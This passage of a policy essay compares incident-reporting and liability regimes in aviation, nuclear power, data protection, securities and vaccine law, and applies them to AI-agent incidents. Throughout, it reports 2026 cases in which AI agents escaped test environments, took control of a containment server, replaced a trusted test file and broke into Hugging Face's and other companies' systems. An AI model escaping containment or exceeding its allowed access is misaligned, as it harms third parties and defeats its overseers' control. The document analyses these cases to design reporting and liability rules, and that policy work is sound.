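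An authority that later wanted to prove a model defective could apply the *Wheels* approach more easily to break-ins than to wrong answers. Every model gives some wrong answers, just as every car can skid, but software rarely breaks into another company's servers in normal operation. A developer might reply that the break-ins happened with safeguards switched off, but it could hardly call those conditions unforeseeable if it had chosen them. It could still argue that any finding of a defect should apply only to such tests, because *Wheels* lets a manufacturer confine a defect to a distinct type of use. The court's example was a part that fails in police cars but not family cars.

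Two reporting tracks, like NHTSA's, would catch some of the earlier warnings. Regulators could require companies to report access to an outside system within five days, and an agent's escape from its test environment by the 15th of the next month. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, so the escape report would have been due on 15 June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

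## Near misses and official findings in aviation and nuclear power

NHTSA declined to make car companies report near misses because of the burden. Aviation authorities have required such reports for decades, so an airline may have to call an investigator about a flight that landed safely with nobody hurt. Nuclear plant operators must likewise report faults that released no radiation. American nuclear law also provides for an official ruling on whether an accident was "extraordinary", which changes what victims have to prove in court.

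### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines these terms in Annex 13 to the main treaty on civil aviation. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) uses very similar wording. An accident takes place between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it, and it has at least one of these results:

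- someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or being exposed to its jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength or flight and would normally need major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or nobody can reach it.

The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents* defines an incident as any occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect" safety. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. According to a note in Annex 13 quoted in *Serious Incident*, an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result".

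The probability of an accident that did not happen is hard to estimate, and AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigator, does not try to quantify it. AAIA first asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident. If so, it considers the number and strength of the defences that remained, ignoring those that failed. It classifies the event as an ordinary incident if several remaining defences would have had to fail together to cause an accident, and as a serious incident if few or none remained or only luck prevented one.

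This criterion works well for some of the 2026 cases. OpenAI described no safeguard that would have stopped a test from loading the trusted file that the company's agents had replaced, so that episode looks like a serious incident. The visa applications are harder to classify, because an official still had to examine them and might have noticed the problem, but that review is only one defence.

The time limits in Annex 13 leave a gap. In 2013 a fire broke out on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 787 parked empty at Heathrow with its power off. Nobody had boarded intending to fly, so the fire was not an "accident" and ICAO did not require an investigation. The pilots' federation IFALPA objects in its *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023) that the definitions are too restrictive, since the same fire would have been hard to put out in flight.

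### Events that airlines must report without any injury

American law lists the events that count as serious incidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain other events. The main events other than accidents fall into five groups.

| Kind of event | What the operator must report |
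|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Flight controls malfunction; turbine debris escapes other than through the exhaust; part of a propeller blade comes off in flight; more than half of the main electronic displays go blank |
| Reliance on the last backup | A large aircraft has to keep flying on emergency electrical power or its only remaining hydraulic system, or loses the thrust of two or more engines |
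| Crew | Injury or illness prevents a required crew member from working |
| Near collision | Pilots have to follow an automatic warning to avert a substantial risk of collision; an airliner uses the wrong runway or has to take immediate action to avoid something on the runway |
| Fire, collision or outside damage | Fire or collision in flight; evacuation of a large aircraft through its emergency exits; more than $25,000 of damage to other property |

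Most of these are facts that the crew or a mechanic can observe. The hydraulic example is the most useful model for AI because the aircraft may land normally even though one more failure could have caused a crash. A comparable AI rule would require a report whenever only the last working safeguard stopped an agent.

The rule also requires an operator to file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one. A regulator can therefore hear of many near misses and spend time only on those that look important.

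### How the NTSB finds a probable cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an accident to find its "probable cause" and recommends ways to prevent another. It does not write or enforce safety rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", so nobody has a burden of proof. Investigators can enter the site, take the wreckage and demand records by subpoena. The NTSB alone decides how to test the evidence and extract data from it, and its work normally has priority over that of other federal agencies unless they suspect a crime. The staff draft a report, and the five members of the Board vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024).

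The NTSB has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it depends on outside experts. The agency's document *The Party System* describes how it invites companies and other organisations to take part in investigations. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to join. The participants, called parties, check the facts in the investigators' reports and may propose a cause, but they do not help write the analysis. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. A company that reviews its own procedures after an accident must give the NTSB the findings.

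The NTSB often invites companies that may be to blame for an accident to join the investigation. In 1996 a cargo fire destroyed a Federal Express plane, and investigators soon suspected a DNA synthesizer. Its owner, Chiron, and its manufacturer, PerSeptive, joined the investigation. They believed that something else on board might have started the fire and asked for the cargo list. The NTSB refused because Federal Express considered the list a trade secret. Federal Express had sued both companies, which feared that it would use the NTSB's report against them.

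A federal appeals court dismissed the companies' petition. Edwards (1999), in *Chiron Corporation and PerSeptive Biosystems, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board*, explained that they had no reason to fear the Board's report being used against them in suits for damages, because Congress had barred every part of it from such suits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* distinguishes the Board's report, which contains the probable cause, from an investigator's factual report, which a court may admit. A jury can therefore learn what investigators found in the wreckage, but not the Board's conclusions.

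Edwards gave two reasons for this approach: companies that may have caused an accident have valuable information and can learn how to prevent the next one, and using Board reports in court would draw the NTSB into private disputes. The approach disadvantages victims, who seldom take part in the investigation and must pay their own experts to establish a cause that a public body may already have found. Companies also have an incentive to steer the investigation away from themselves. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite these conflicts of interest.

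The NTSB depends on companies for expertise, but it can expel a party that withholds information and then subpoena what it needs. METR was in a much weaker position when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because it needed OpenAI's invitation.

### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

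The FAA then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. They send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

Two rules protect the reporter. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prohibits the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. In that case, under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

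- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they filed a report within 10 days.

The pilot therefore has to prove only the filing date, which the slip shows. The exceptions cover the worst conduct, as well as accidents, which the NTSB investigates anyway.

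NASA has received more than two million reports and alerts the FAA and others to hazards it finds in them. It warns that the number of reports on a problem does not measure how common the problem is. Protection from penalties distorts the figures, because people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file. Suppose pilots make 100 errors that a controller notices and 100 that nobody else sees. If they report 50 of the first group and 5 of the second, the errors that controllers notice will look ten times as common.

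Other aviation reporting is more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, compared with a median of 6% for drug reactions. Most of the collision reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7%. Bird strikes are probably reported more often partly because they leave visible evidence and are rarely the pilot's fault. An AI agent's misconduct is easy to miss and may embarrass the team that ran the test, so the voluntary reporting rate would probably be closer to the rate for drug reactions.

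A confidential system could still have helped at OpenAI. A member of the team that saw the agents' message board in May could have reported it without having to identify a culprit. But NASA's system protects individuals, so an AI version would need separate rules on whether a report also protects the employer.

### Nuclear reports within hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set three reporting deadlines when it revised its notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, in 2000. An operator has one hour to report that it has declared an emergency, four hours to report events such as the automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report certain less urgent problems, including a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. Many of these events also require a written report within 60 days.

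The eight-hour category covers near misses at an earlier stage than the aviation list does. If a routine test shows that none of a plant's emergency pumps would have started, the operator must report it even if nobody needed the pumps. A similar AI rule would have applied on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the server meant to keep its agents off the internet. With an eight-hour deadline, the report would have been due that day or the next, about five days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

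The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. The scale has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 3 | Serious incident | |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | |
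| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

An event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safeguards. A near miss that involves only the loss of safeguards cannot be rated above level 3, even if the plant came very close to disaster. National authorities assign the ratings and can change them as evidence arrives. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and raised it to level 7 within about a month. Such revisions are acceptable because the scale is meant for communication and no one's right to compensation depends on it.

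### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system of insurance and government funds to pay for nuclear accidents. Victims still had to sue under ordinary state law, where they might have to prove that the operator was negligent. To make claims easier after the worst accidents, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) created the category of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and let the regulator require operators to waive certain defences in advance, through their insurance and indemnity contracts. The waivers take effect only if the regulator declares such an occurrence.

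| Issue in a suit for damages | Without a declaration | After a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Was the operator at fault? | State law applies, and the victim may have to prove negligence | Nobody has to prove it |
| Did the victim's own conduct contribute? | The operator can use any argument that state law allows | The operator cannot argue this, unless the victim caused the harm on purpose or failed to limit it |
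| Did the victim sue too late? | The state's deadline applies | Under the 1966 wording, the operator cannot object if the victim sued within three years of being able to know of the injury and its cause, and within ten years of the accident |
| Was there an injury, did the accident cause it, and how large was the loss? | The victim has to prove it | The victim has to prove it |

The regulator has to make two separate findings. The first, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* calls a substantial release, requires either offsite property contamination above set levels or a radiation dose to someone offsite above a limit. The limit is 20 rems for the whole body or bone marrow, 30 for the thyroid and most other organs, and 60 for the skin. Nobody has to have actually received such a dose, because the rule covers people who "were, could have been, or might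 be" exposed.

The second finding is substantial damage, and the regulator can base it on any one of these facts:

- within 30 days, five or more people outside the plant died or went to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the radioactive material or its other hazards;
- one person suffered or will probably suffer at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million;
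- at least 50 people suffered or will probably suffer $5,000 or more each, with a total of at least $1 million.

A dose above the limit does not prove that anyone was hurt. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the release test establishes only that something exceptional happened. The limits are meant to be low enough that substantial damage would be extremely unlikely without a substantial release.

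The procedure favours the operator when the regulator does nothing. If the NRC publishes a notice asking for information and does not declare the event extraordinary within 90 days, the event counts as not extraordinary unless the NRC extends the deadline. The 1966 Act barred courts from reviewing the decision either way.

### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated, badly damaging its core. Some radioactive material escaped, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to consider whether the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". A staff panel studied the evidence and held a hearing in Harrisburg, where seven people spoke.

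The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980), issued on 16 April, found that the release test had not been met. The panel had calculated the dose for an imaginary person who always moved to the place with the most radiation, and some of its totals required this person to be in two places at once. The calculated doses were still only about 1/25 to 1/4 of the limits. The highest dose that any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, or roughly 1/270 of the whole-body limit.

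Lawyers for the victims proposed a different imaginary person, a child who stayed at the plant's boundary, always downwind, through all 43 days of iodine releases. They argued that this child's thyroid dose could exceed the limit. The NRC rejected the scenario as unrealistic. Accepting one impossible person and rejecting another was consistent, because an exaggerated estimate below the limit shows that the true dose was also below it, while an exaggerated estimate above the limit does not show that anyone could have received that dose. The lawyers had a better argument about the rule's wording, which was that "could have been" does not specify how far-fetched a scenario may be, so the NRC had to decide that after the accident.

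The NRC made no finding on damage because both tests had to be met. It was also unsure how to count lost business, lower property values and mental suffering, and whether Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release. By 2000, insurers and others had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly for the evacuation, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). This was more than 14 times the $5 million threshold. The rule counts losses from appropriate steps to avoid radiation, so the accident would probably have passed the damage test. The rule's drafters had considered large losses with a small release extremely unlikely.

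Three Mile Island is a level 5 accident on INES, which takes the destruction of the core into account. It is not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because the American test for that covers only effects outside the plant.

### What the ruling changed

More than 2,000 people sued for personal injuries. Without a declaration of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, state law determined whether they had to prove negligence and how long they had to sue. Federal courts also had no jurisdiction, because the Act then let them hear only cases about such occurrences. Different courts had to decide similar questions until Congress moved the cases to federal court in 1988.

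The appeals court in *In Re TMI* (Scirica, 1996) held that 42 people had sued too late. They had already missed Pennsylvania's two-year limit when they filed suits in 1985, but they also sued in Mississippi, which allowed six years. The 1988 law then applied Pennsylvania's rules to all the cases, including those already under way. A declaration might have saved some of these claims, since the waiver allowed three years from when a victim could have known of the injury and its cause.

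Plaintiffs would still have had to prove that radiation had caused their illnesses. The Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* reported in 2002 that the claims of 1,990 people had ended without a trial. Causation would have been hard to prove at doses as low as the NRC estimated, even if plaintiffs did not have to show negligence.

In 1980 the NRC said the accident showed that the criteria needed another look, and one commissioner considered the permitted doses too high. In 1985 the NRC proposed lowering the main dose limit from 20 rems to 5 and replacing estimates of financial loss with facts that are easier to count, such as the number of people evacuated. Electricity companies objected that this would extend the waivers to accidents that were not exceptional. In 2000 the NRC withdrew the proposal and rejected a petition that the campaign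 group Public Citizen had filed in July 1979 on behalf of five local residents. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* criticised the delay and the outcome. A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, argues for removing the threshold.

An official ruling on whether an event qualifies can thus determine who must prove what afterwards, even if it doesn't assign blame. A similar two-part test for AI could exclude the opposite kind of case from Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face had a clear equivalent of a release, since agents ran code on 41 of another company's servers, but nobody has published a figure for the financial damage. If a law required both a release and financial damage, Hugging Face might have to prove negligence after one of the most serious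 known incidents involving AI agents.

### What an AI investigator would need

Aviation rules show that an independent investigator of AI incidents would first need the evidence preserved. After a reportable event, an aircraft operator must keep the flight recordings, maintenance records, wreckage and internal documents about the event until the NTSB releases them. For an AI agent, the equivalent evidence includes the logs, the messages between agents, the model's weights, a copy of the test environment, and the company's internal messages, which can show when staff recognised a problem. The duty to preserve evidence should begin with the event, because a developer that waits for an official request may already have erased some of it by rebuilding a server.

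The investigator would also need access to the model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give a government agency extensive "black-box" access, which means sending the model inputs and studying its outputs, and some "white-box" access to its internal workings. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would need to extend to internal tests to cover the prototype in the Hugging Face case. The NTSB's control over testing would also be worth copying, because an investigator who can choose the scenarios and run them independently does not have to rely on transcripts chosen by the developer or on a model that is itself under investigation.

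An investigator would need authority over other companies as well as the developer. The evidence about the Hugging Face attack was divided between OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside computing service. In Anthropic's case, it was spread across Anthropic, its supplier Irregular, a software registry and the companies that Claude entered. An investigator with subpoena power could have compared all of these records without waiting for the companies to contact one another. The investigator could also have given Hugging Face a formal role because, unlike most airline passengers, it had technical evidence to offer, including the logs that identified one of OpenAI's servers.

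If the investigator's conclusions also decided who had to prove negligence, developers would have a strong reason to contest every finding and volunteer as little information as possible. A legislature could avoid this by giving the investigation to one body and the legal ruling to another. The second body could use the investigator's factual report, as American courts do after a plane crash, and decide for itself whether the event qualifies as a safety incident.

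## Data breach notices and proof of adequate security

Airlines and nuclear plants report problems with their own equipment, whereas data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that an intruder broke into. In the EU, that organisation may also have to prove in court that its security was adequate.

### Notify within 72 hours or justify silence

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a controller that becomes aware of a breach must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. If it takes longer, it must explain why. It can send the details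 in phases.

A controller need not notify the authority of a breach that is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The law's preamble adds that the controller must be able to demonstrate this. Suppose a thief steals a laptop that holds customer records. The company probably doesn't have to report the theft if it can show that the disk was encrypted and the password was safe, but it does if nobody knows whether the encryption was on. Article 33 also requires the controller to document every breach, reported or not, so that the authority can check its decisions later.

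The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data, according to guidelines reposted on Issuu. This trigger is later than the FDA's for medical devices, because suspicion alone does not start the period. But under the preamble, controllers should have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has happened. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* points out that a company does not have to finish its risk assessment before it notifies, and probably cannot pause the 72 hours while it investigates.

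### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would extend the deadline for breach notices from 72 to 96 hours and require a notice only if the breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025).

The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", since first reports contain few details. The new threshold is a much bigger change because doubt about the risk would no longer require a company to report. Suppose a company cannot tell whether an intruder copied its customers' addresses. Today it has to report, because it cannot show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal it could decide not to report, because it has no grounds for concluding that a high risk is likely.

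"Likely to result in a high risk" is also the existing threshold for warning the people affected. Authorities would therefore stop receiving notices of breaches that fall between their current threshold and this higher one. Such breaches are too minor to require warning those people but could still reveal a pattern. The argument for the change is that large numbers of minor notices take up staff time. The GDPR abolished an older general duty to tell authorities about data processing because that duty was costly and did not always improve protection.

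The proposal is not yet law. A compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), went to the member states on 21 May. The proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament after the latest amendments of 27 July, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Member states' leaders want agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU progress report, 2026).

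### Who proves that security was adequate

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court which side had to prove whether the agency's security was adequate.

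In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to provide protection appropriate to the risk, not to prevent every attack. The court also held that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate.

| Question in a claim for damages | Who has to prove it |
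|---|---|
| Were the security measures appropriate? | The controller has to prove that they were |
| Did the claimant suffer damage? | The claimant, though a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough |
| Did poor security cause the damage? | The controller can avoid liability by proving that it did not |

The agency had also argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders, but the Court of Justice rejected this as a complete defence. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, for example because the attack would have done the same damage even with proper security.

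To decide whether security measures were appropriate, a national court first identifies the risks and how likely and severe they were. It then asks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. It has to examine how the measures worked in practice, so a good written policy is not enough. The court does not always need an expert's report, and it cannot treat one as automatically decisive.

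The Court of Justice gave two practical reasons for putting the burden of proof on the controller. The first was that it encourages controllers to do everything they can to prevent breaches. A taxpayer cannot inspect a tax agency's servers, and the Court's second reason was that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if claimants had to prove that the security was poor.

If all six million people received €510, the agency would owe about €3 billion. The requirement to prove damage limits this liability, because each claimant has to show that their fear is well founded in their own circumstances.

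### When the company decides that the clock has started

American securities law protects investors, who may have no connection to the people whose data leaked. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important, under Item 1.05 of a public filing called Form 8-K. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the deadline is four business days after the company *determines* that the incident is material.

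Suppose a company confirms on Monday 1 June that an intruder has stolen customer data. Its GDPR notice is due on Thursday 4 June. If it takes three weeks to decide that the theft is material, its SEC filing is due on Friday 26 June. If it decides that the theft is not material, it has no SEC filing deadline.

The SEC expects companies to assess materiality promptly, but to punish a delay it has to show that the company should have decided sooner. In a case from before the current rule, Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell investors until September 2016. In 2018 its successor, Altaba, paid $35 million to settle the SEC's charges. Under the GDPR, an authority can compare the date of the notice with the date in the company's records. Ireland fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for failing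 to notify promptly and to document a breach, according to CookieLawInfo.

Companies can also disclose an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no deadline. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the form, describes how the retailer Upbound Group used it in 2026 for incidents it called "not material" but promised to reassess. ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counted 80 cybersecurity filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, of which only 26 used Item 1.05. Some of the other incidents were probably minor, but an outsider cannot tell how many.

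Financial trade groups want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that Item 8.01 and companies' periodic reports are adequate. Without Item 1.05, however, a company that judged an incident material would no longer have a four-day deadline to disclose it.

### The pending rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would give the U.S. government much earlier notice by requiring covered critical infrastructure organisations to report a qualifying incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The 72 hours would start when the organisation reasonably believes the incident has occurred. A company could still argue about when its belief became reasonable, but it could not delay reporting until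 it had decided whether the incident mattered to investors.

These duties do not apply yet. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed a statutory deadline of October 2025. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer organisations and match other federal rules more closely.

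### Whether notices reduce harm

The best-known evidence comes from American state laws that require companies to warn people whose data has leaked. The states adopted these laws in different years, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft before and after each law, using Federal Trade Commission data for 2002 to 2009. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

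That benefit is modest, though the true figure could be higher. The data came from victims' complaints, and a warning may lead more victims to notice a theft and complain. The estimate covers only warnings to individuals, who can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, so it does not show whether a confidential notice to an authority prevents anything.

CookieLawInfo cites an analysis by the law firm Linklaters that found breach notices to authorities had risen by an average of 66% compared with the GDPR's first year. As with reports of drug reactions, a higher count could mean more breaches or better reporting, so it is weak evidence about harm.

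### An AI agent in another company's systems

If an AI agent breaks into a company, these laws mostly look to the company it entered.

| Rule | Company that the agent entered | Developer of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Must notify if the agent compromised personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Probably no duty, unless it was a controller or processor of that data |
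| SEC, Item 1.05 | Must disclose if it is a public company and judges the incident material | Probably no duty, unless it is a public company and the incident is material to its own investors |
| State breach laws | Must notify if certain kinds of personal information leaked | Usually no duty for another company's data |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Must report a qualifying incident if the rule covers it | No duty for an incident at another company |

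A developer could try to argue that it was not a controller because it never decided to collect the data. An authority might disagree if the developer kept the data its agent had copied, but that argument is untested. Materiality also depends on which company's investors are being considered. A break-in that costs a small supplier $2 million could be material to the supplier but not to a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

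All of these rules apply only when data is lost or a business is harmed. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that a U.S. company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific rule. On that basis, the visa applications and the UK institute's test would probably not have required notice from anyone.

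A reporting duty that falls only on the victim works badly when the victim does not know about the breach. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but two of the companies whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing. If the several hundred rows of data in one of those cases described people in the EU, that company's 72-hour reporting period could not have started before Anthropic contacted it on 27 July 2026. Anthropic had identified the incidents by 24 July and voluntarily notified the companies about three days later.

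Under the GDPR, a processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then decides whether to notify the authority. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to warn any organisation whose systems its agent had entered, so that the organisation could cancel stolen passwords and meet its own notification deadlines. The rule would also need to require the developer to search the logs.

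If Hugging Face's users sued it under the GDPR over stolen personal data, Hugging Face would also bear the burden of proving that its security was appropriate. It could not escape liability merely because the attack came from outside. The judgment places no similar burden on OpenAI to prove that it had contained its agents properly.

A legislature could extend the approach of C-340/21 to developers. If an agent escaped, the developer would have to prove that its containment measures suited the risk, though the escape alone would not prove them inadequate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could point to its repairs after the server takeover of 5 July, but it would have to explain why restarting the test two days later was reasonable, given the warnings its staff had seen since May. OpenAI would lose if the evidence on that point were evenly balanced.

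## Injury claims in which the law presumes the cause

In most injury claims, the claimant has to prove what went wrong and that it caused the harm. EU data protection law makes an organisation prove that its security was adequate. American nuclear law can spare victims from proving negligence, but they still have to prove causation. A few laws go further and presume the cause once the claimant has proved some simpler facts.

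### The vaccine injury table

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people in the United States who believe a vaccine injured them can claim compensation from the government. Judicial officers called special masters decide the claims. A claimant can win by proving that the vaccine caused or significantly aggravated the injury, or by showing that the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time (Federal Register, 2017).

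That list is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaccine injury table*. It has four entries for tetanus vaccines.

| Condition | When the first symptom must appear |
|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Brachial neuritis, a disorder of the nerves of the shoulder and arm | After 2 to 28 days |
| Shoulder injury from the injection | Within 48 hours |
| Fainting | Within 1 hour |

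The CDC, the U.S. public health agency, uses anaphylaxis as its example. In a hypothetical case, a woman has a tetanus shot at 10 a.m., and at 11:30 her throat swells and her blood pressure collapses. She has to prove that she had the vaccine, that her reaction meets the table's definition of anaphylaxis, and that it began within four hours. She does not have to explain how the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the claim by proving that something else, such as a wasp sting, was the cause, but she wins if the cause remains unknown. If the reaction had begun at 3 p.m., she would have had to prove that the vaccine caused it.

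The table's definitions make the presumption less helpful for some injuries. A shoulder injury qualifies only if no other condition would explain the symptoms, so the claimant has to rule out other causes before the presumption applies.

### Proving an unlisted injury

Margaret Althen, aged 49, received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccines in March 1997. Eighteen days later she sought treatment for a headache, painful eye movements and blurred vision, and within another four days she had lost the sight in her right eye. She had a disease that damages the insulating layer around nerve fibres in the central nervous system.

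Had she developed brachial neuritis after 18 days, today's table would give her the presumption. It does not list her actual illness for tetanus vaccines. The Federal Circuit's *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005) set out what a claimant in her position must show by a preponderance of the evidence:

1. a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury;
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury;
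3. a suitable interval between the two.

Althen's expert, a neurologist who specialised in immunology, testified that the tetanus vaccine had caused her injury and that her symptoms had begun within a medically accepted period. A special master rejected the claim because she had no peer-reviewed research linking the vaccine to her illness. The Federal Circuit held that she did not need any, because the Act lets claimants rely on medical opinion. The court thought the Act allowed a finding of causation even though medicine had not established such a link at the time. Timing alone would not have been enough, nor would merely ruling out other causes.

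Once Althen had met the test, the government had to prove that something unrelated to the vaccine had caused her illness. Its doctors did not rebut her expert's testimony that the hepatitis A vaccine had no known link to the illness, so she won, more than five years after filing her claim.

The court added that close calls on causation should be resolved in the claimant's favor. Claimants can still lose doubtful cases. In *White v. HHS* (2025), the claimant argued that the evidence was evenly balanced and that this required compensation, but the Federal Circuit ruled for the government.

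### Software under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

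The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A model released in November 2026 still falls under the 1985 directive. If a later update changes the model substantially, the updated model counts as a new product from the date of the update.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive eases this burden, first through disclosure. For example, an AI agent that a family uses to tidy their computer might delete ten years of photographs that they had not backed up. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the agent's last message and the empty folder, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the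 court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help when logs are as long as those from the Hugging Face attack.

The directive lets the defendant rebut all five presumptions in the table below but does not say how, so the last column gives possible rebuttals in the case of the photographs.

| What the family establishes | What the court presumes | How the developer might rebut it |
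|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Prove by other means that the agent was safe |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that the agent complied, or that the rule did not apply to it |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Show that the user had told the agent to delete the folder |
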